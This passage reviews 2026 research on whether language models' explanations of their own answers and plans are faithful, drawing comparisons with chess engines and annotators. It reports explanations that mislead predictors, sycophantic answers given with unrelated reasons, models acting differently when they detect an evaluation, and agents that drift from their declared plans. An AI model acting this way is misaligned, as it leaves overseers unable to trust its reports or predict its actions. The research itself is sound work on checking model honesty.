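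Every model's explanations helped the predictors. Averaged over five predictors, the gain ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, equivalent to 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. It varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8 per cent for diabetes and 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more helpful explanations, but there was no clear trend with size among the proprietary models.

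These figures aren't purely about later explanations, because Mayne and colleagues randomized whether the model gave its answer or its explanation first, and an explanation that comes first can affect the answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, separate the two cases by collecting both step-by-step reasoning and justifications written after the answer. They used human participants as well as language models for some of the predictions. Mayne and colleagues describe that study's results as positive too.

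The test would have trouble detecting that Claude's explanation of its sum is unfaithful. A predictor who reads "I carried the 1" would expect the right answer to 27 + 57, and Claude would probably give it. Only certain mistakes would distinguish the two methods. Someone who forgets to carry in 36 + 59 gets 85, while a rough estimate that is too high could produce 105. A good prediction score is therefore evidence that the explanation describes the pattern of a model's answers, but the model may produce that pattern by a different method.

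### Other models explain the answer almost as well

A sensible explanation might help a predictor no matter which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalized gain for each family's three best models.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
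|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations were consistently better than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. Part of the advantage could come from a model having seen its own reasoning trace, but the Gemma 3 models don't write one and still had an advantage.

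The difference is small, however. Explanations by other models provided between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain, so most of what helped the predictors was available to an outsider who knew only the question and the answer. The rest need not come from a model observing its own computation. A model that gives unusual weight to age when it diagnoses patients may also do so when it writes about them. Its explanations would then fit its answers better than another model's, even if it worked out each explanation from scratch using the patient's description. An annotator who shares a player's taste for attacking chess has the same kind of advantage in explaining that player's moves.

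### Explanations that mislead every predictor

In one of the moral dilemmas, a car will kill four men if it goes straight on and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the two groups, so that going straight on would kill the women. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that GPT-5.2 would go straight on again, but it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

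Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. They list rates for ten models, including 5.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen 3 model. Most of the leading models were between 6 and 9 per cent. Explanations that mislead only three or four of the five predictors don't count, so the share that would mislead a typical reader is probably higher.

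The dilemma suggests that models might be hiding a bias they have learned not to mention. The researchers checked for this by looking at which changes between two questions went with misleading explanations. In the income task, changes of sex, race or age did not make misleading explanations more likely. In the breast cancer task, the risk was 1.83 times as high when the patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy, but it hardly changed when they differed in degree of malignancy, which affected the models' answers most. Most of the misleading explanations therefore look like failures to describe a complicated judgement, although the dilemma may be an exception.

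### Whether the predictor reads the explanation

The result depends partly on the predictor, as it depended on the player in the tests of chess plans. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* describes tests in which language models had to predict the output of a program that classifies texts. The program classified half of the sample correctly and half incorrectly, so a predictor that always gave the correct class would score 50 per cent. Predictors that received only a description of the task and the names of the classes scored above 70 per cent on several datasets. They must therefore have matched at least 40 per cent of the program's mistakes without any information about the program itself.

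The predictors changed few of their predictions when given explanations. On one set of biographies, a useful description of the class "dentist" and a misleading one led to the same average score. Explicitly telling the predictors to imitate the program generally made their predictions worse. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, as with anger and annoyance, probably because the predictors couldn't simply solve the task themselves.

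Mayne and colleagues' measure partly accounts for this by subtracting how well the predictor does without an explanation. A good explanation can still score low if the predictor ignores it, so a more attentive reader could gain more than the reported amount. A reader who already predicts the model well could gain less.

### The case against measuring faithfulness this way

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper from July 2026, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue that current tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. They say that a language model can give different answers to the same question, that trivial changes such as a missing comma can alter its answer, and that tests which remove part of the input are unreliable because the model may still answer from general knowledge.

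Their objections mainly concern tests that delete or mask words, and they exclude prediction tests in a footnote because they see those tests as rooted in the ideas of faithfulness and plausibility. But they cite Mayne and colleagues' work among the studies of faithfulness, so it is fair to ask how well the objections apply to those results.

Mayne and colleagues asked two models the same questions repeatedly to measure the effect of inconsistent answers. They then calculated the gain for an ideal predictor that always names the model's most likely answer.

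| Model | Measured gain | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34.9% | 91.0% |

Herrewijnen and colleagues are right that a single run can make an explanation look worse than it is, but the effect can be measured. Qwen3-32B fell 64.4 percentage points short of perfect prediction, and its own inconsistency accounted for 22.2 of those points, about a third. For Gemma-3-27B, the share was about 14 per cent.

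Sensitivity to wording probably doesn't explain the gains either. The predictor predicts the same answers with and without the explanation, so erratic answers make both predictions harder. They could hide a real gain, but they are unlikely to produce a false one in all 18 models. Mayne and colleagues also found similar results with different wordings of the prompt.

The objection about removing input applies least here, because most of the related questions describe complete cases from real data. If a model names a symptom as its reason but actually answers from general knowledge, its answer won't change when the symptom does, and a predictor who trusted the explanation will be wrong. The test then correctly counts against the explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that an unchanged answer can itself be evidence of an unfaithful explanation.

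When a transformer explains an answer in the same conversation, its attention can draw on activations from the point where it computed that answer. Their more fundamental argument, that a language model has no access to the process behind its answers because it produces the explanation in the same way as any other text, is therefore too strong about what is available to the model. The addition example shows that a model can fail to use these activations, and the advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points is weak evidence that models sometimes succeed.

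Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend judging self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. A doctor, for instance, could treat an explanation as an argument to weigh. This is sensible when the doctor can check the argument against the patient's records. Faithfulness still needs to be measured, though, since they also hold that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

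### Compare the model with the engine's annotator

An engine chooses the move and a person explains it. Nunn's notes on Deep Blue therefore gave an independent opinion about the chess, though they were not evidence of what the machine had calculated. A model's explanation of its own move isn't independent in this way. If the model misreads the position when choosing a move, it may misread it the same way when explaining the move, and the explanation will then fit the move but repeat the mistake.

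An annotator can get the record of an engine's search but has no inside knowledge of it, whereas a model may have access to information about its original computation but can't be given a readable record of it. The best current tools for reading activations don't yet provide such a record. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of three tools that describe a network's activations in words than when it read the conversation alone. The tools usually picked up both the feature that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but they hardly ever connected the two as cause and effect.

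Chess annotators also have reasons to please their readers, but those reasons can't affect the engine's move. A language model's training shapes both its answer and its explanation. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that training on people's preferences can make models sycophantic, meaning they shift their responses towards what the user believes. They mention that OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after users complained about this. A sycophantic model might change its answer to suit the user and then give a plausible reason that doesn't mention the user's opinion.

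Models can also be rewarded during training for accurate explanations. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring an explanation by how well an outside judge can use it to predict the model's behaviour, and training the model on that score. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, and they improved on new cases, including prompts from a different source. Training them to write open-ended explanations had weaker and more mixed results.

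Pres and colleagues describe two ways to make a model's descriptions of itself match its behaviour. Training can change the descriptions or the behaviour. If it changes the behaviour, a model that claims to refuse every request containing the word "bomb" would start doing so, and its explanation would become accurate without the model having learned anything about itself. An annotator can't change an engine this way, because writing that Stockfish values the bishop pair doesn't make Stockfish value it. Either kind of training is useful to someone who only wants to know what the model will do next. Changing the behaviour doesn't help someone investigating a past decision, and it could mislead them if they apply the retrained model's description to the old model.

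Researchers can rerun the choice in both cases, though a language model usually has to answer many times before and after an edit. Karvonen and colleagues used 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one experiment, they asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the range is actually 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", it made this mistake once in 30 responses. The original names evidently caused the mistake, and the evidence for that doesn't depend on Gemma's explanation of its own behavior. A complete investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, costs about one or two dollars.

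A language model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, so a rerun under test conditions may not reproduce its original choice. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that a model had recognized the questions as an evaluation. This problem doesn't arise with engines, because an engine's search takes no account of whether a position comes from a test.

### From single answers to long plans

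Nearly all of this evidence concerns short answers that researchers can check within seconds. Mayne and colleagues used questions with two possible answers and say that extending their measure to free text is an open problem. Their measure is also an average, and they warn that it may not give enough assurance where the worst case matters.

Suppose a model proposes moving a company's customer records to new software over six months. It recommends running the old system alongside the new one, saying that a failed transfer would stop orders. A checker can test whether the model chose the plan for that reason before anyone carries it out. The checker changes the prompt so that orders don't depend on the records, asks for a plan twenty times, and sees whether the model still recommends running both systems. It is much harder to check whether the plan is good. In chess, a stronger engine can play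 out the alternatives from the same position as often as necessary, but the company can move its records only once and may not learn for months whether running both systems was worth the cost.

A plan also commits the model to later decisions, and errors in predicting those decisions accumulate. If an explanation raises a reader's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent for each decision, and the errors are independent, the chance of predicting ten in a row correctly rises only from about 3 to 11 per cent. Predicting an agent's whole course of action therefore requires much better explanations than predicting its next answer.

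The agent may not follow the plan at all. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models write a plan for a task and then carry it out one action at a time, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. A program checked whether the agent completed, in the declared order, all the steps that the program could match to actions. The agent could take any number of extra actions in between. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed, with the lowest and highest percentages among the three models.

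| Tasks | All plans | Shortest plans | More than ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household (ALFWorld) | 21.5–27.4 | 53.3–91.7 | 0.0 |
| Websites (Mind2Web) | 28.2–44.6 | 62.4–73.3 | 4.2–11.3 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 12.1–25.4 | 33.3–47.9 | 0.0–3.6 |
| Websites (WebArena) | 42.2–67.9 | 65.9–84.5 | 5.4–32.5 |

Success rates fall with plan length partly because one missed step fails the whole plan. If an agent completes each step 90 per cent of the time, it will complete a three-step plan 73 per cent of the time and an eleven-step plan 31 per cent of the time. Gemma's results on WebArena are close to this, at 76.1 and 32.5 per cent. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek's rate fell from 73.3 to 5.9 per cent, so long plans there failed more often than this calculation predicts. The figures for the longest household plans come from very few runs.

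Leaving a plan can be right when circumstances change, but Oota and colleagues found that agents did better with programs that enforced the declared type of plan. Success rose from 48 to 92 per cent on the household tasks and from 36 to 44 per cent on software repair. Sticking to the plan may not account for all of the improvement, because the plan type that worked best on the household tasks carries out several candidate plans and keeps the best result, which would help even if the original plan was poor.

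An agent can also complete the declared steps without the plan having caused them. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites earlier evidence that agents' plans and their reasons for using tools may be plausible justifications that don't determine the outcome. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for the influence of a plan inside the network. They let an agent write a plan for a household task and recorded its actions and observations. They then replayed the same history to the model with the request for a plan and the plan itself removed, and compared the activations just before each action:

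contrast = 1 − cosine similarity of the two sets of activations

A contrast of 0 means that removing the plan did not change the direction of the activations. In Llama-3.1-70B, the average contrast was 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second. The plan's influence seems to have faded quickly once the agent had something newer to respond to.

The plan may have faded less than the drop in contrast suggests. The agent's comments on its first action often repeat part of the plan, and they stay in both versions of the history. Removing the plan also shortens the history, which can change the activations by itself. In a smaller set of runs with Qwen3, a reasoning model, the contrast grew over time, reaching about 0.13. Mehta and Datta therefore don't claim that agents forget their plans.

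Their method could be adapted to test a plan as an explanation. A checker would remove or alter one reason in the plan, along with every later repetition of it, and see whether the agent's next action changes. In the customer records example, the checker could delete the sentence about failed transfers and let the agent continue in a copy of the system until the point where it would switch off the old system. This tests the reason's effect on one decision. Tests of decisions that depend on events in the following months would have to wait until those events happen, or until someone can simulate them well enough for a meaningful result.
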